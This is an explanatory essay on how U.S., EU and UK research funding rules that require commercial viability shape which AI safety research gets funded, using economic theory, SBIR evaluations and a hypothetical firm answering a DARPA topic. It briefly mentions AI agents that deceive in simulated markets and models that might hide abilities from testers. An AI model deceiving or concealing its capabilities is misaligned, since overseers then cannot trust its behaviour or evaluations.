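# Which AI safety research survives when public funding requires commercial viability

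## How public research programmes require commercial viability, and what counts as safety research

Some public funders judge a proposal on scientific merit alone, while others support only work they expect to lead to a sale, either to a private customer or to a part of government such as the military. A commercial requirement is a funding rule that makes support depend on expected or past sales, private investment or matching funds.

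AI safety research aims to keep artificial intelligence systems from causing serious harm. Researchers look for weaknesses in AI systems, test how they behave, study how they work inside, and try to work out how people could keep control of systems more capable than today's. A bank or an army will pay for some of this work. Other parts of the field produce theorems, or arguments that a danger is real, and it is hard to say who would buy these. The effect of a commercial requirement on the field depends on how strict the requirement is and which parts of the field have a buyer.

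The main American programme that requires commercial viability is Small Business Innovation Research (SBIR), which Congress created in 1982. Under SBIR, federal agencies reserve part of their outside research budgets for small firms. The Congressional Research Service's *Small Business Research Programs Reauthorized After Six-Month Lapse* (2026) lists four aims: to stimulate innovation, to use small firms for the government's own research needs, to bring disadvantaged people into technology, and to increase the private commercialisation of federally funded research. A smaller related programme, Small Business Technology Transfer (STTR), dates from 1992 and pays for joint projects between firms and research institutions. The two programmes have put more than $81 billion into over 34,000 firms, according to the Small Business Administration's *Administrator Loeffler Applauds SBIR-STTR Reauthorization*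 (2026).

### The forms a commercial requirement takes

The most direct way to require commercial viability is to limit who may apply. SBIR and STTR fund only for-profit, American-owned businesses with 500 or fewer employees, according to CSIS's *SBIR and STTR Reauthorization and the Future of Small Business Innovation* (2026). A university group or a charity therefore cannot lead a project, but it can join one. In STTR, a non-profit research institution must do at least 30% of the work and the firm at least 40%.

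A softer form of the requirement is to score proposals partly on commercial potential. The National Science Foundation (NSF), the main American funder of basic science outside medicine, does this in its own SBIR programme. Under its current rules, reviewers judge each proposal on intellectual merit, benefit to society and commercial potential, meaning the prospect of significant results in the commercial market (NSF, 2026). The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), the Pentagon's agency for high-risk research, asks for different evidence. Its *Phase II Proposal Instructions* (2026) require applicants for a development award to file a report on the company's commercialisation record and explain how the project would prepare for later sales or follow-on work.

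The law partly determines how much weight the score carries. The SBIR statute, the U.S. Code's section on *Research and development*, requires agencies to base development awards on scientific and technical merit and feasibility, "considering, among other things," commercial potential. It lists four kinds of evidence for that potential: the firm's record of commercialising research, funding commitments from private or other non-SBIR sources, commitments to fund the stage after the award, and any other sign of a market. On paper, an applicant that is weak on all four can still win on scientific merit.

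Instead of a plan, some funders require a cost share, which is the part of a project's cost that the recipient must pay from non-federal funds. The Technology Reinvestment Project, a defence programme of the 1990s, required cost sharing for entry. The Department of Energy (2022) generally requires it for research and development but exempts SBIR work, and NSF forbids SBIR applicants to offer it voluntarily. SBIR introduces matching later, once a firm has a prototype. NSF will add between $50,000 and $500,000 to a development award when investors or customers also contribute money.

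The last form of requirement depends on a firm's past performance. A firm that has won many awards can lose the right to apply for new ones if too little of its revenue comes from outside the programme. The Small Business Administration moved to tighten this rule in *Updated Minimum Performance Standards for Commercialization* (2026).

### One firm's path through SBIR

Halyard is a hypothetical company of six researchers who want to know why AI agents, systems that act on their own over many steps, learn to deceive. They set up as a business because a non-profit could not apply for SBIR funding. In September 2026 DARPA published a real SBIR topic that suits them fairly well, "Influence Benchmarks for AI Systems". It is a conventional topic, which means the agency specifies what to build rather than letting the firm propose it, as in an open topic.

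DARPA wants a simulated marketplace in which AI agents bid against one another while the developers measure how the agents adapt, collaborate or deceive. The testbed must rely only on queries to a model and its outputs, without access to its internal activity. This restriction has already changed Halyard's plans, because one of the six had hoped to read signs of deception from that activity, which does not fit the topic.

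Phase I, the feasibility stage, is open by statute to ideas that "appear to have commercial potential". Halyard's Phase I lasts twelve months. It must define the market's rules by month 2, show agents built on at least ten different language models by month 9, and finish with a working proof of concept in which the market reaches more than 90% allocative efficiency. Allocative efficiency is roughly the share of possible gains from trade that the bidders capture.

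In Phase II, the development stage, a DARPA award is typically worth $1.8 million, and this topic allows two years. Halyard builds a set of reference agents against which a customer can compare a new model. At least one simulates a human user to test whether the AI being tested encourages delusions or wears down military discipline. By month 15 the firm must quantify how collaboration and deception change market outcomes. It delivers the source code by month 21 and a final report by month 24. The report includes a plan for transition, which means getting the funded technology into use by a military service, another agency or the market. DARPA offers free help with transition.

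SBIR funding stops in Phase III, so somebody else has to pay. DARPA describes who that might be under the heading of dual-use applications. In American defence procurement, the U.S. Code's *Definitions* section applies "dual use" to products, services and processes "capable of meeting requirements for military and nonmilitary applications". (Writers on AI risk often use the phrase differently, for technology that is open to misuse.) On the civilian side, DARPA expects AI companies to want such a benchmark because people are suing them over their systems' influence on users. It concludes that market demand is strong, without naming a purchaser or price. The reasoning is plausible, but Halyard could not use it to secure financing.

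Halyard might also sell to the government. Congress defined commercialisation as developing products or services and delivering them "for sale to or use by the Federal Government or commercial markets", so a tool whose only customer is the Air Force counts in full. The test is whether any buyer exists, public or private. The Volpe Center's *Small Business Innovation Research (SBIR) Common Definitions* (2026), a glossary for the Transportation Department's programme, repeats Congress's wording and defines innovation as something new or improved that has "marketable potential".

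Research can also qualify for Phase III without a sale, which matters for safety work. Under the statute, Phase III includes research continued with non-SBIR federal money, provided that an agency picked the work competitively, by peer review or on merit. If NSF's computer scientists gave Halyard an ordinary research grant to extend its SBIR project, that would be Phase III. Halyard could hardly build its application on this, though, because reviewers must score commercial potential, and a plan to win another grant does little to show it.

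If the Air Force does buy the testbed, it will get the marketplace, the reference agents and the metrics. Answering Halyard's founding question, why deception arises, was never one of the deliverables. Halyard's staff may have learned a good deal about the answer and can publish what they learned, but no one in the chain has paid them to pursue it.

Halyard would have had less money at NSF but more freedom over its subject, because the agency takes proposals in nearly all technology areas and does not buy the results. The firm would have sent a short pitch and, if invited, applied for up to $305,000 in Phase I and up to $1.25 million in Phase II. NSF expects to make about 180 SBIR Phase I awards and 80 Phase II awards a year. Because NSF has no in-house military customer, Halyard would have had to argue that it had a market elsewhere.

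### The law since April 2026

Congress let the authority for SBIR and STTR expire on September 30, 2025. Senator Ed Markey wanted to extend the existing law for a year and reform it afterwards, while Senator Joni Ernst wanted the reforms first. For more than six months, agencies could not issue new calls or commit new money, and CSIS judged that the stoppage put thousands of small firms at risk of layoffs and suspended research. Firms with sales could get through the stoppage more easily than firms that depended on awards.

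The lapse ended on April 13, 2026, when President Trump signed the U.S. Congress's *Small Business Innovation and Economic Security Act* (2026), Public Law 119-83, which extends both programmes to September 30, 2031. The Act keeps the three phases but requires agencies to train contracting officers in Phase III awards and to record those awards more carefully. From fiscal year 2027, each agency must also cap the number of proposals a firm may submit.

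The largest change is the strategic breakthrough award, a new kind of Phase II award of up to $30 million over at most 48 months. Its conditions come close to requiring that the firm already have a buyer. The firm must have won a Phase II award before and must show through market research that its technology is an effective solution. It must also match the award in full with new private capital, new government money from outside the first two phases of SBIR and STTR, or both, all raised as a result of the award.

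The Defense Department, now also called the Department of War, must set stricter conditions. At least 20% of the required match has to be new Defense money, so a firm seeking the full $30 million needs $6 million from the department's other budgets. The technology must be ready enough for use and meet a high-priority military need, and a senior acquisition official must have committed to including it in the department's forward budget plan. When choosing winners, agencies must weigh several factors, including whether a federal customer has said it intends to buy and whether private investors have undercapitalised the technology area. The second factor on its face favours work that the market neglects, but Congress did not exempt such work from the matching requirement.

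Congress capped these awards at 0.50% of an agency's "extramural budget", which is what the agency spends on research outside its own laboratories, and had agencies take the money from their SBIR allocation. The law firms Wiley Rein, in *SBIR/STTR Reauthorization Brings New Opportunities and Obligations to Consider* (2026), and Crowell & Moring, in *SBIR/STTR Programs Reauthorized After Six-Month Lapse* (2026), report this cap correctly. The Congressional Research Service mistakenly puts it at 0.5% of an agency's SBIR funds.

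An agency with an outside research budget of $10 billion must set aside 3.2% of it, or $320 million, for SBIR. The statute lets it spend up to $50 million of that on breakthrough awards. On the other reading, the ceiling would be $1.6 million, and an agency would need an SBIR budget of $6 billion to make one full-sized award. That is more than all agencies together spent on SBIR in fiscal year 2022. Only agencies that must spend more than $100 million a year on SBIR may make breakthrough awards. Those agencies can now give up to about 16% of their SBIR money to companies that have found matching funds. Crowell & Moring also write that a previous Phase I award is enough for a company to qualify, but the statute requires a Phase II award.

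### How much research money the rules govern

SBIR is a small part of federal research. Agencies with outside research budgets above $100 million must spend 3.2% of them on SBIR, and those with budgets above $1 billion must spend another 0.45% on STTR. In fiscal year 2022, the eleven participating agencies committed $4.4 billion to SBIR and $662 million to STTR. The president's proposals for fiscal year 2026 include $112.9 billion for Defense Department research and development, according to a Congressional Research Service analysis. That is 62% of the federal total, which implies a total of about $182 billion. The two small-business programmes come to less than 3% of this, though the ratio is rough because the years differ. Most federal research money is awarded under other rules, many of which include no requirements about customers. However, much of the Defense Department's share pays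 to develop things the department intends to use, so SBIR's percentage understates the share of federal research money spent with a buyer in mind.

Britain and the EU each have some research funders that assess commercial prospects and others that don't. The European Innovation Council's Accelerator, part of the EU research programme Horizon Europe, backs start-ups and small firms, and its reviewers judge their market prospects. Under its 2025 rules, its grants covered at most 70% of a project's cost. The European Research Council, also part of Horizon Europe, judges proposals on scientific excellence alone. In Britain, Innovate UK normally asks companies to pay part of the cost and describe a route to market, while the research councils, which belong to the same umbrella body, fund university science without requiring a customer. Horizon Europe runs until the end of 2027, so the EU's division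 should last through 2026, though the percentages may change from call to call.

### Sorting safety research by its buyer

Security and robustness tools have the clearest market, so they should meet a commercial requirement with little trouble. They find or fix weaknesses that let someone trick an AI system or corrupt its data, or that make it fail under unusual conditions. Any organisation that relies on AI is a possible customer, and armies have a particular interest because their enemies will look for these weaknesses. DARPA has sought proposals for tools to red-team AI-enabled ground and air systems on the battlefield, which means attacking them as an adversary would to expose their faults.

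Evaluation also has buyers. It is often sold as AI assurance, which means testing, evaluating and certifying AI systems as a product or service. ExecutiveGov's *DOW, ODNI Seek Proposals for AI Evaluation Harness & Benchmark Framework* reports that the Defense Department and the office that oversees the American intelligence agencies want industry to supply software for testing AI systems against government criteria. SBIR law suits such work, because Congress specified that testing and evaluation for weapons systems counts as a commercial application. But a customer who will pay to learn whether a model leaks data or misleads its operators may have no interest in whether a future model could hide its abilities from testers. Legal eligibility also doesn't create demand. Of the 41 small-business topics in DARPA's *Active announcement topics* for 2026 and early 2027, which include battlefield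 transfusion and underwater concrete printing, only the one that Halyard answered is plainly about evaluating the safety of AI.

Some interpretability research, which tries to understand how AI systems arrive at their behaviour, is easier to justify commercially than the rest. DARPA's AI Forge report (2026) makes interpretability the first theme of an initiative for university researchers, and calls for methods that fit particular users' roles and are shown to work on benchmarks drawn from military missions. This is evidence that a government will fund the research, which is weaker than evidence that it will buy the results. It also shows that methods built for particular users are closer to a sale than basic research. A display that shows an officer when to distrust a targeting aid could become a product. A study of how a network represents the idea of truth might turn out to be worth far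 more, but it has no obvious buyer.

Formal verification uses mathematical proof to show that a system meets a precise specification. Its commercial viability depends largely on what is being proved. Makers of aircraft, chips and secure computers have reason to pay for it, because a single fault can cost them a great deal. Proofs about the behaviour of large AI models are much further from any product, partly because nobody has written a full specification of what such a model should do.

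Alignment theory studies what would make an AI system pursue the goals its designers intend, and when training might produce a system that only appears to pursue them. The usual result is a paper that anyone can read, including AI companies that did not pay for it, so a firm can hardly sell the result to them. A large AI developer may employ theorists for its own purposes, but this does not give an outside firm any sales to forecast.

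Research on catastrophic risk, such as estimates of how people could lose control of advanced AI or use it to kill on a large scale, is hard to sell for a different reason. If the work prevents a disaster, almost everyone benefits, but the public pays for things collectively only through governments. A ministry may commission a study, but private customers are scarcer, and the companies best placed to use the findings may not welcome them.

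Safety research is non-commercial if nobody expects an identifiable customer, private or public, to buy its results. This includes most alignment theory, much work on catastrophic risk, and the less applied parts of interpretability and verification. The label applies to individual projects, not whole fields, and it can change. For example, if a new law required AI companies to prove some property of their models, it would create buyers for that proof within months.

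### Three meanings of "starved"

People who worry about commercial requirements often say that the requirements starve this kind of work. The claim can mean three things, and evidence for one may not support the others.

The plainest meaning is scarcity, where non-commercial safety research gets little money from all sources combined. Testing this means adding up grants, gifts and company budgets and comparing the sum with a benchmark, such as spending on safety work that does sell or an estimate of the research's value to society. Scarcity may have nothing to do with commercial requirements. A programme that handles less than 3% of federal research money could drop its requirement without changing the total much.

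Another meaning is selection, in which a commercial requirement leads a funder to choose different projects than it would have chosen otherwise. This can happen whatever the size of the budget. Selection is also hard to observe from outside. Lists of rejected proposals would reveal some of it, but they omit the theorist who never founded a company and Halyard, which won its award and changed its research question. Good evidence would have to compare similar applicants, or similar funds, with and without the requirement.

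Discontinuation happens when a project's grant ends and no customer takes over the funding. The team then breaks up or turns to something that sells, even though the project may have been well funded, well chosen and successful on its own terms. Finding out how often this happens requires following projects for years after the last payment. A philanthropist who doubled the money for new safety grants would ease scarcity but could leave the rate of discontinuation unchanged, in which case twice as many teams would be looking for work three years later.

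## What economic theory predicts

The standard case for funding research through taxes comes from two economists at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute. Richard Nelson's "The Simple Economics of Basic Scientific Research" (1959) and Kenneth Arrow's "Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention" (1962) argue, by different routes, that private firms spend too little on producing knowledge and that the shortfall is worst in basic research. Neither paper considers a rule that makes public money follow private demand, but their argument implies a good deal about what such a rule would do.

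### Why firms underinvest in knowledge

Nelson began with a firm that sees a large demand for some invention. According to the summary in *Apresentação* (Albuquerque 2008), an introduction to a Brazilian reprint of the article, the firm may still be right not to pursue the invention if developing it with the science of the day would cost more than it would earn. The firm can pay for an applied project if the missing knowledge is cheap to get, but if it is expensive, someone has to do basic research first. The results of that research are hard to predict, and they tend to benefit many organisations that didn't pay for it, an effect economists call spillovers. Nelson concluded that society should decide deliberately how much basic research to support, and he thought universities were the best place for it because they have reasons to publish quickly.

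Nelson ends his article by worrying that Defense Department policies could be drawing universities and scientists away from basic research. Albuquerque adds that in 2007 the department put 2% of its research and development money into basic research and 89% into development, while the other federal agencies together put 47% into basic research. Nelson's concern also applies to SBIR, which counts a sale to the armed forces as commercialisation.

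Arrow argued that research produces information, which is hard to sell. Copying it costs so little that the first buyer can pass it on for almost nothing and ruin the seller's market. Buyers also can't tell what a piece of information is worth until they have it, and by then they have no reason to pay.

Patents solve only part of this problem. In Arrow's example, researchers discover that a metal resists high heat. A patent might let them charge everyone who uses the metal for that purpose. But another inventor who reads the result and then tests chemically related metals has also used the information, and so has anyone who benefits from that inventor's findings. No workable patent law could make all of them pay. Patents help basic research least, because its only use is as an input to more research, where it is hardest to trace who owes what to whom.

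Appropriability, the share of a result's value to society that its producer can collect as revenue, is usually low. *Do Firms Underinvest in Long-Term Research?* (Budish, Roin and Williams, 2015) cites earlier estimates that even drug companies, which rely heavily on patents, collect only 2% to 20% of the social value of their innovations.

Arrow also found a bias against big advances. Suppose every firm in a competitive industry makes a product for $10 a unit, and an inventor finds a way to make it for $9. The inventor can charge a royalty of $1 a unit and keep the whole gain, while the price stays at $10. If the new method costs only $2, the inventor may earn the most by charging a royalty of $5, because the resulting price of $7 attracts many more buyers. Consumers then keep part of the gain, so the inventor's reward is less than the invention's value.

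Research is also risky, and insuring it against failure would weaken the researchers' motive to succeed, much as fire insurance makes owners less careful. A large company can spread the risk over many projects, though Arrow considered this an imperfect remedy. He concluded that the government, or some other agency "not governed by profit-and-loss criteria", would have to finance research for society to get the right amount. A commercial requirement reintroduces those criteria when the agency chooses among proposals.

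### AI safety knowledge as a public good

One person's use of a public good leaves no less of it for others, and nobody can stop others from using it. Most goods lack at least one of these properties. *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (Blomquist, Siegel et al., 2025) gives an oil reserve as an example of a private good, which lacks both. Ocean fish are a common good, since anyone may catch them but each catch leaves fewer. A satellite network is a club good, because its operator can shut people out but one subscriber does not use up another's signal. A stable climate and a low risk of world war are public goods.

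Blomquist and colleagues argue that markets may provide too little AI safety for the same reason they provide too little climate protection. The company that takes a safety measure pays for it, but everyone benefits. Each company or country can therefore hope to benefit from the others' spending without adding its own.

The public-goods argument fits some kinds of safety work much better than others. A published proof in alignment theory is a public good, because anyone can use it without leaving less for others. A security filter that runs on its maker's servers is closer to a club good, since the maker can refuse service to anyone who doesn't pay. An auditor's week of testing is a private good, because the auditor can't spend the same week on another client.

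Safety work can also be a public good because of the harm it prevents. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review of research on AI risks, points out that many harms fall on people other than the AI company and its customers, such as the victims of AI-generated sexual images. Companies therefore have too little reason to spend money preventing these harms, even when they could easily buy a tool to do so.

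*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025), a paper on requiring AI developers to carry insurance, notes that exploratory safety research also has high upfront costs and produces benefits that others can use for free. It concludes that the market probably supplies too little of this research and that public grants remain essential.

The public-good argument is weaker in two cases. First, someone with enough at stake may pay for a public good alone, even though everyone else benefits too. Blomquist and colleagues apply this idea, which they take from the economist Mancur Olson, to powerful states, but it could also describe an AI company that expects to lose heavily from an accident. Second, some safety measures also make AI systems more capable, and a company will pay for those out of self-interest. In both cases, private money may fund research that looks unsaleable to outsiders.

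Market structure also affects investment in safety. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models a supply chain in which one company provides a language model and several competing firms build products on it. Competition generally pushes the product firms to invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's profits. But the model provider may invest too little, because it does not receive the full value its safety work creates for the product firms. If these results hold in real markets, safety features in customer-facing products should attract more private money than research on the underlying systems.

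### Research with late payoffs

A firm may also avoid research because the payoff comes late. Budish and colleagues separate this from appropriability in a simple model. A firm brings an invention to market if

EML × π ≥ c

where c is the cost of doing so, π is the yearly profit under patent, and EML, the effective monopoly life, is the number of years the firm can expect to earn that profit, with later years counting for less. Society would want the invention whenever

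ETL × v ≥ c

where v is its yearly value to society and ETL, the effective total life, is the expected number of years before something better replaces it, again discounted.

The ratio π/v is the share of the yearly value that the firm can capture, and EML/ETL falls as development takes longer. An American patent lasts 20 years from filing, and drug companies usually file before clinical trials begin, so every year of trials removes a year of protected sales. Managers may also be more impatient than society. As a result, firms take on too few projects and choose the wrong ones, passing over a slow project in favour of a quick one that is worth less.

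Budish and colleagues tested this using cancer trials. Regulators usually want evidence that a cancer drug prolongs life, which takes longest to gather from patients who would live for years anyway. A private company funded a three-year trial in advanced prostate cancer, while the government's National Cancer Institute funded an 18-year trial in prostate cancer that had not spread. Among trials from 1973 to 2011, Budish and colleagues counted nearly 12,000 for cancers that had spread to distant organs, about 6,000 for cancers confined to one place, and only about 500 for prevention. A five-year survival rate ten percentage points higher was associated with 8.7% fewer trials for that group of patients.

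Evidence from leukaemias and other blood cancers suggests that early cancers have fewer trials because of delay, rather than because scientists have fewer promising ideas. For blood cancers, regulators accept blood counts and similar measurements in place of survival, so trials can be short even when patients live long. Among these cancers, higher survival did not go with fewer trials.

Society also prefers quick results, so the researchers compared publicly and privately funded trials. A survival rate ten percentage points higher was associated with 8.6% fewer publicly funded trials and about 13% fewer privately funded ones. Essentially all of the roughly 120 trials with a known sponsor that lasted more than 20 years had public funding. All six drugs that regulators had approved for preventing cancer relied on either publicly funded trials or a substitute for survival data.

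Budish and colleagues estimate that Americans diagnosed in 2003 lost 890,000 years of life because of long delays. Shorter trials would have saved lives even if every sponsor had been perfectly patient, so this estimate doesn't measure the firms' bias. The study also can't separate the bias due to patents from the bias due to impatience, and about half the trials list no sponsor.

The evidence applies only partly to AI safety. Alignment theorists usually have no expiring patents, and no regulator requires them to run 18-year trials. But the part of the model about impatience doesn't depend on patents or regulators. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) makes a similar prediction about AI companies, because precautions cost money now while their benefits are late and uncertain. It also acknowledges a lack of direct studies of safety investment in the AI market.

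The blood-cancer result suggests one remedy, an early measurement that reliably predicts whether a future AI system will be safe. With such a measurement, firms could show results sooner, and more private money might follow. No such measurement is yet as well accepted as blood counts are in leukaemia.

### What a grant adds

Even a good project may be a poor use of a grant if someone else would have paid for it. Additionality is the work or value that exists because of a grant and would not have existed without it. (American policymakers fought over this in the 1990s as the "but for" question in defence conversion.) A simple measure is

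added value = (1 − p) × V

where V is the project's value to society and p is the chance that someone else would fund it. If p is 1, the grant adds nothing, however valuable the project.

The four projects below are invented, and so are their numbers. Each costs $1 million, and the funder has $2 million.

| Project | Value to society (V) | Expected revenue | Appropriability | Chance of other funding (p) | Added value |
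|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot security filter | $4m | $3m | 75% | 0.9 | $0.4m |
| Evaluation service | $6m | $1.8m | 30% | 0.5 | $3m |
| Interpretability toolkit | $8m | $0.8m | 10% | 0.05 | $7.6m |
| Alignment theory | $10m | $0.1m | 1% | 0 | $10m |

A funder that requires commercial viability picks the filter and the evaluation service, the only two projects that earn back their cost. Together they add $3.4 million. A funder that chooses by added value picks the toolkit and the theory, which together add $17.6 million. Budish and colleagues' model supports the second choice. In it, a subsidy helps when a project would lose money for a firm but benefit society by more than it costs, and is wasted on projects that firms would pursue anyway.

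The example assumes that the least saleable projects are the most valuable, which widens the gap between the two pairs, but most of the gap comes from p. If all four projects were worth $5 million each, the commercial pair would add $3 million and the other pair $9.75 million.

The assumption that the research works matters more. Suppose the theory project has only a one in ten chance of producing anything useful. Its expected value and added value both drop to $1 million. The best pair is then the toolkit and the evaluation service, which together add $10.6 million. The theory project needs a better than three in ten chance of success to stay in the best pair, which many theorists would hesitate to promise.

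The formula also leaves out any value created when a grant replaces an investor's money and the investor spends it on something else. It also omits the economic damage done by taxes, which makes a public dollar cost society more than a dollar. To use the formula, a funder would have to estimate V and p before the work began. Nelson (2006), in *Reflections on "The Simple Economics of Basic Scientific Research"*, thinks that neither he nor Arrow fully understood this difficulty in their early papers. In many cases, he writes, the people involved did not even imagine the path that research eventually took, let alone give it a probability. A commercial requirement has the same problem, because forecasts of revenue from an invention that doesn't exist yet are also guesses.

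### The case for requiring customers

Arrow's own paper contains a good argument for funding marketable work. Investors avoid risky projects that would be worth doing, so a small firm may be unable to fund even a product that would sell. If bank lending and venture capital worked badly enough, p might be 0.2 for the filter and 0.1 for the evaluation service. The commercial pair would then add $8.6 million, the same amount as the toolkit and the theory if the theory has one chance in ten.

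This argument supports requiring firms to show future sales much more strongly than it supports requiring them to bring matching money. A firm that has already persuaded investors has shown that the capital market is working in its case. Congress partly addressed this problem in the new breakthrough awards by counting only matching money raised as a result of the award, but it is hard to prove that an investor would not have invested otherwise.

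Another defence of commercial requirements is that the market for safety can grow. Customers may refuse to buy unreliable AI systems, and courts may make companies pay for the damage they cause. Either would turn some of safety's social value into revenue. The insurance paper goes further and suggests that mandatory insurance could finance research. If developers had to join a mutual insurer, which its policyholders own, they would in effect be paying into a joint research fund. However, a company cannot pay out more than it owns, so liability gives it little financial reason to distinguish between a disaster that would bankrupt it and one a hundred times worse.

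Growing demand also weakens the case for grants to commercial projects. Suppose a new law made evaluation compulsory and raised the evaluation service's p from 0.5 to 0.9. Society would be more likely to get the service, but the grant would add only $0.6 million instead of $3 million. A funder that shifted its money toward projects with new customers would be funding work that others had just started to pay for.

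Sales do provide information that a panel of experts lacks. Researchers may overrate their own work, while a customer who pays for it has at least decided that it is useful. In a comment printed with Arrow's paper, Charles Hitch of RAND described what happens when a funder can compare only promises. Before the Second World War, aircraft companies built prototypes with their own money, and the Army Air Corps flew them against each other before awarding a production contract. Later, the Air Force chose among drawings. Companies became optimistic about performance and cost, and the Air Force tended to favour the most optimistic ones. A funder that asked alignment theorists to estimate V could expect similarly optimistic answers.

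But a sale shows what a product is worth to the buyer. When the main beneficiaries are strangers or people not yet born, the price reflects little of its value to them. A buyer may also pay for a safety tool because it makes a system more capable or satisfies an auditor. Independent teams can instead test research by trying to reproduce its results, and a funder can release money in stages or check later whether AI developers used the work. Hitch's prototypes are an argument for testing things before buying many of them, which a government can do without requiring a commercial market.

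Commercial projects can also produce public knowledge. The San Francisco Fed's *reasons for public support of research and development* (1998) notes that applied industrial research spills over to other firms. Nelson's favourite example is the transistor. William Shockley's team at Bell Laboratories, a corporate laboratory, built a semiconductor amplifier that worked, but not in the way they had predicted. Shockley saw that the accepted physics was wrong or incomplete, and the theoretical work that followed won a Nobel Prize. Nelson came to believe that most modern science, including university science, is in fields organised around practical problems. An AI security firm might make a similarly basic discovery while fixing a customer's chatbot.

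V should include the value of such discoveries. But with p at 0.9, a grant for the filter adds only a tenth of the filter's value, spillovers included. The filter would have to be worth $100 million to society for a grant to add as much as one for alignment theory that was certain to work. Spillovers also run from public research to commercial work. Terence Kealey opposes government funding of science, but *A Science Funding Contrarian*, an Issues in Science and Technology review of his work, responds that private drug development relies greatly on knowledge from publicly funded research. A security firm may likewise depend on earlier academic work that no customer ordered.

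### Predictions that evidence could refute

If the theory of underinvestment is right, programmes with a strict commercial requirement should fund mostly security tools and evaluation. They should fund very little alignment theory or research on catastrophic risk, and much less of either than programmes without such a requirement. If the two kinds of programme support a similar mix of research from similar applicants, the requirement has little effect on selection.

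Awards should make the most difference to firms that have trouble raising money, such as young firms with no sales record. Researchers can test this by comparing firms that narrowly won an award with firms that narrowly lost. If established firms with customers gain as much as new ones, that weakens the argument that these programmes make up for gaps in capital markets. If the narrow losers do as well as the winners, the awards add little for any firm.

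Projects that mostly benefit people who don't pay for them should be more likely to stop when their grants end, even if they succeeded technically. This prediction would be wrong if such projects found new money about as often as projects with customers do, or if stoppages mostly followed poor results, which would suggest that funders were dropping bad research.

Economic theory predicts that private money for AI safety will go mainly to work that the funder can sell or use internally, leaving governments and charities to pay for the rest. Heavy spending by AI companies on open research that helps their rivals as much as themselves would be evidence against the theory. But if that spending came from a few very large companies with a lot to lose, Olson's exception could explain it.

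Two arguments for commercial requirements can also be tested. If sales are a good test of usefulness, safety projects that attracted customers should later prove more useful to other researchers than equally expensive projects that did not. If spillovers from commercial work are large, AI developers should be using methods that first appeared in products built for paying customers. If the methods they rely on come mostly from research that never had a buyer, the only argument left for the requirement would be the one about capital markets.

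## Natural experiments on SBIR awards

To measure the effect of an SBIR award, evaluators must estimate what the winner would have done without it. Early studies did this by comparing winners with similar firms. *The Government as Venture Capitalist* (Lerner, 1999) compared firms that won awards between 1983 and 1985, soon after the programme began, with a matched sample. Over a decade, the winners grew significantly faster and were more likely to attract venture capital, the money professional investors put into young companies in exchange for shares. But the winners outperformed only in regions where venture capitalists were already active, and winning more than one award did not improve a firm's results further.

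Wallsten (2000) was more pessimistic, finding that the awards had no effect on employment and that each dollar of award money replaced a dollar the firm would have spent on research itself. In the formula for added value, this means p is close to 1. Firms that do a lot of research tend to win more awards, so a correlation between awards and research doesn't show which causes which. Wallsten used a model with several equations to separate the two. The data covered 367 winners and 90 rejected firms from 1990 to 1992, according to slides on the National Academies website. An article in the magazine *Regulation* points out that choosing the most commercially promising proposals makes it more likely that awards will replace private spending. Choosing this way also hides the replacement, because the products reach the market and look like success stories.

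Wallsten's firms were publicly traded, though, so they could raise money from shareholders. A company like Halyard, with six employees and no listed shares, has fewer ways to raise money. Both studies also had to assume that their statistical methods accounted for every important difference between winners and other firms. If reviewers can recognise a promising firm by signs missing from the data, the winners will do better later even if the award makes no difference.

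### Narrow winners and narrow losers

Regression discontinuity gets around this problem by comparing firms just above and just below the funding cutoff. If reviewers rank eleven proposals and the agency can afford two, the second-ranked firm is probably much like the third, and a slightly kinder reviewer might have reversed their order. In a single competition, any later difference between the two firms could be luck. Luck averages out across hundreds of competitions, so if firms just above the cutoff consistently do better than those just below it, the award is the likely cause. Researchers usually include firms further from the cutoff too, estimate how outcomes change with rank, and look for a jump at the cutoff.

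The method works only if nobody can move a favoured proposal over the cutoff and nothing except the award changes at that point. Its results apply most directly to firms near the cutoff, so they may be a poor guide to how an award affects a firm with an outstanding proposal.

Howell (2017), in *Financing Innovation*, applied this method to Energy Department SBIR awards, in the first large study of its kind on research subsidies. Officials ranked the applicants in each competition without knowing where the cutoff would fall. A Phase I award, a small grant for testing feasibility, roughly doubled a firm's chance of later getting venture capital. An earlier version, Howell (2014), in *Financing Constraints as Barriers to Innovation*, estimated that the chance rose from 10% to 19%.

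Howell's *Analysis of the U.S. Department of Energy's Energy Efficiency & Renewable Energy* (2019) matched more than 4,500 applicants from 1995 to 2013 with patent and census records. A Phase I award of up to $150,000 increased a firm's patents by about 250%, weighted by how often later patents cited them. It also increased revenue by 15% and employment by 19%. The effects were larger for young firms, and the effect on patents shrank by 20% with each SBIR award the firm had won before.

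Economic theory predicts this if awards fill gaps in the capital market. Howell concluded that the money helped because it paid for prototypes, and found it unlikely that investors had treated the award as a seal of approval.

The larger Phase II awards had much less effect than the Phase I awards. They roughly doubled citation-weighted patents but had no measurable effect on revenue or employment. Phase II competitions had too few applicants for regression discontinuity, so Howell compared winners with losers, which tends to overstate the award's effect. Almost 40% of Phase I winners never applied for Phase II, and a disproportionate share of these firms had raised venture capital. NBER's *Mechanisms and Impacts of Innovation Policy*, Howell's summary of this research, suggests that the rules deterred them, because a Phase II applicant could not change its business strategy or be more than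 half owned by investors.

### The Air Force's two kinds of topic

The Energy Department rarely buys what the small firms it funds invent, but the Air Force often hopes to. *Opening Up Military Innovation* (Howell, Rathje and colleagues, 2025) studies what happened when the Air Force began letting firms choose what to propose. The Air Force's conventional topics were narrow. For example, one was for a conductive coating to replace silver paint on advanced aircraft. From May 2018, the Air Force added one open topic to each round of conventional topics.

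The two kinds of topic used the same review process. Three evaluators independently scored each proposal, one each for technology, team and commercialisation. The commercialisation score covered potential sales inside and outside government. The Air Force added up the scores and funded proposals from the highest total down until the money ran out. Both kinds therefore had a commercial requirement, but differed in who decided what to build.

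Howell and colleagues' data cover 21,365 proposals that 6,701 firms submitted between 2003 and 2019. Their main sample contains 2,283 firms that applied between 2017 and 2019 and had never won an SBIR award. Of these, 1,227 applied to one of 328 conventional topics and 1,056 to one of six open topics. Open awards paid about $50,000 for three months' work, and conventional awards about $150,000 for nine months.

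The researchers checked whether evaluators had manipulated the results. Applicants did not bunch just above the cutoff, and firms on either side had similar histories of patents, contracts and investment. A single evaluator would also have had trouble helping a favoured applicant win, since for 81% of applicants at least one of the three scores conflicted with the final decision. For example, a loser might have a higher technology score than a winner.

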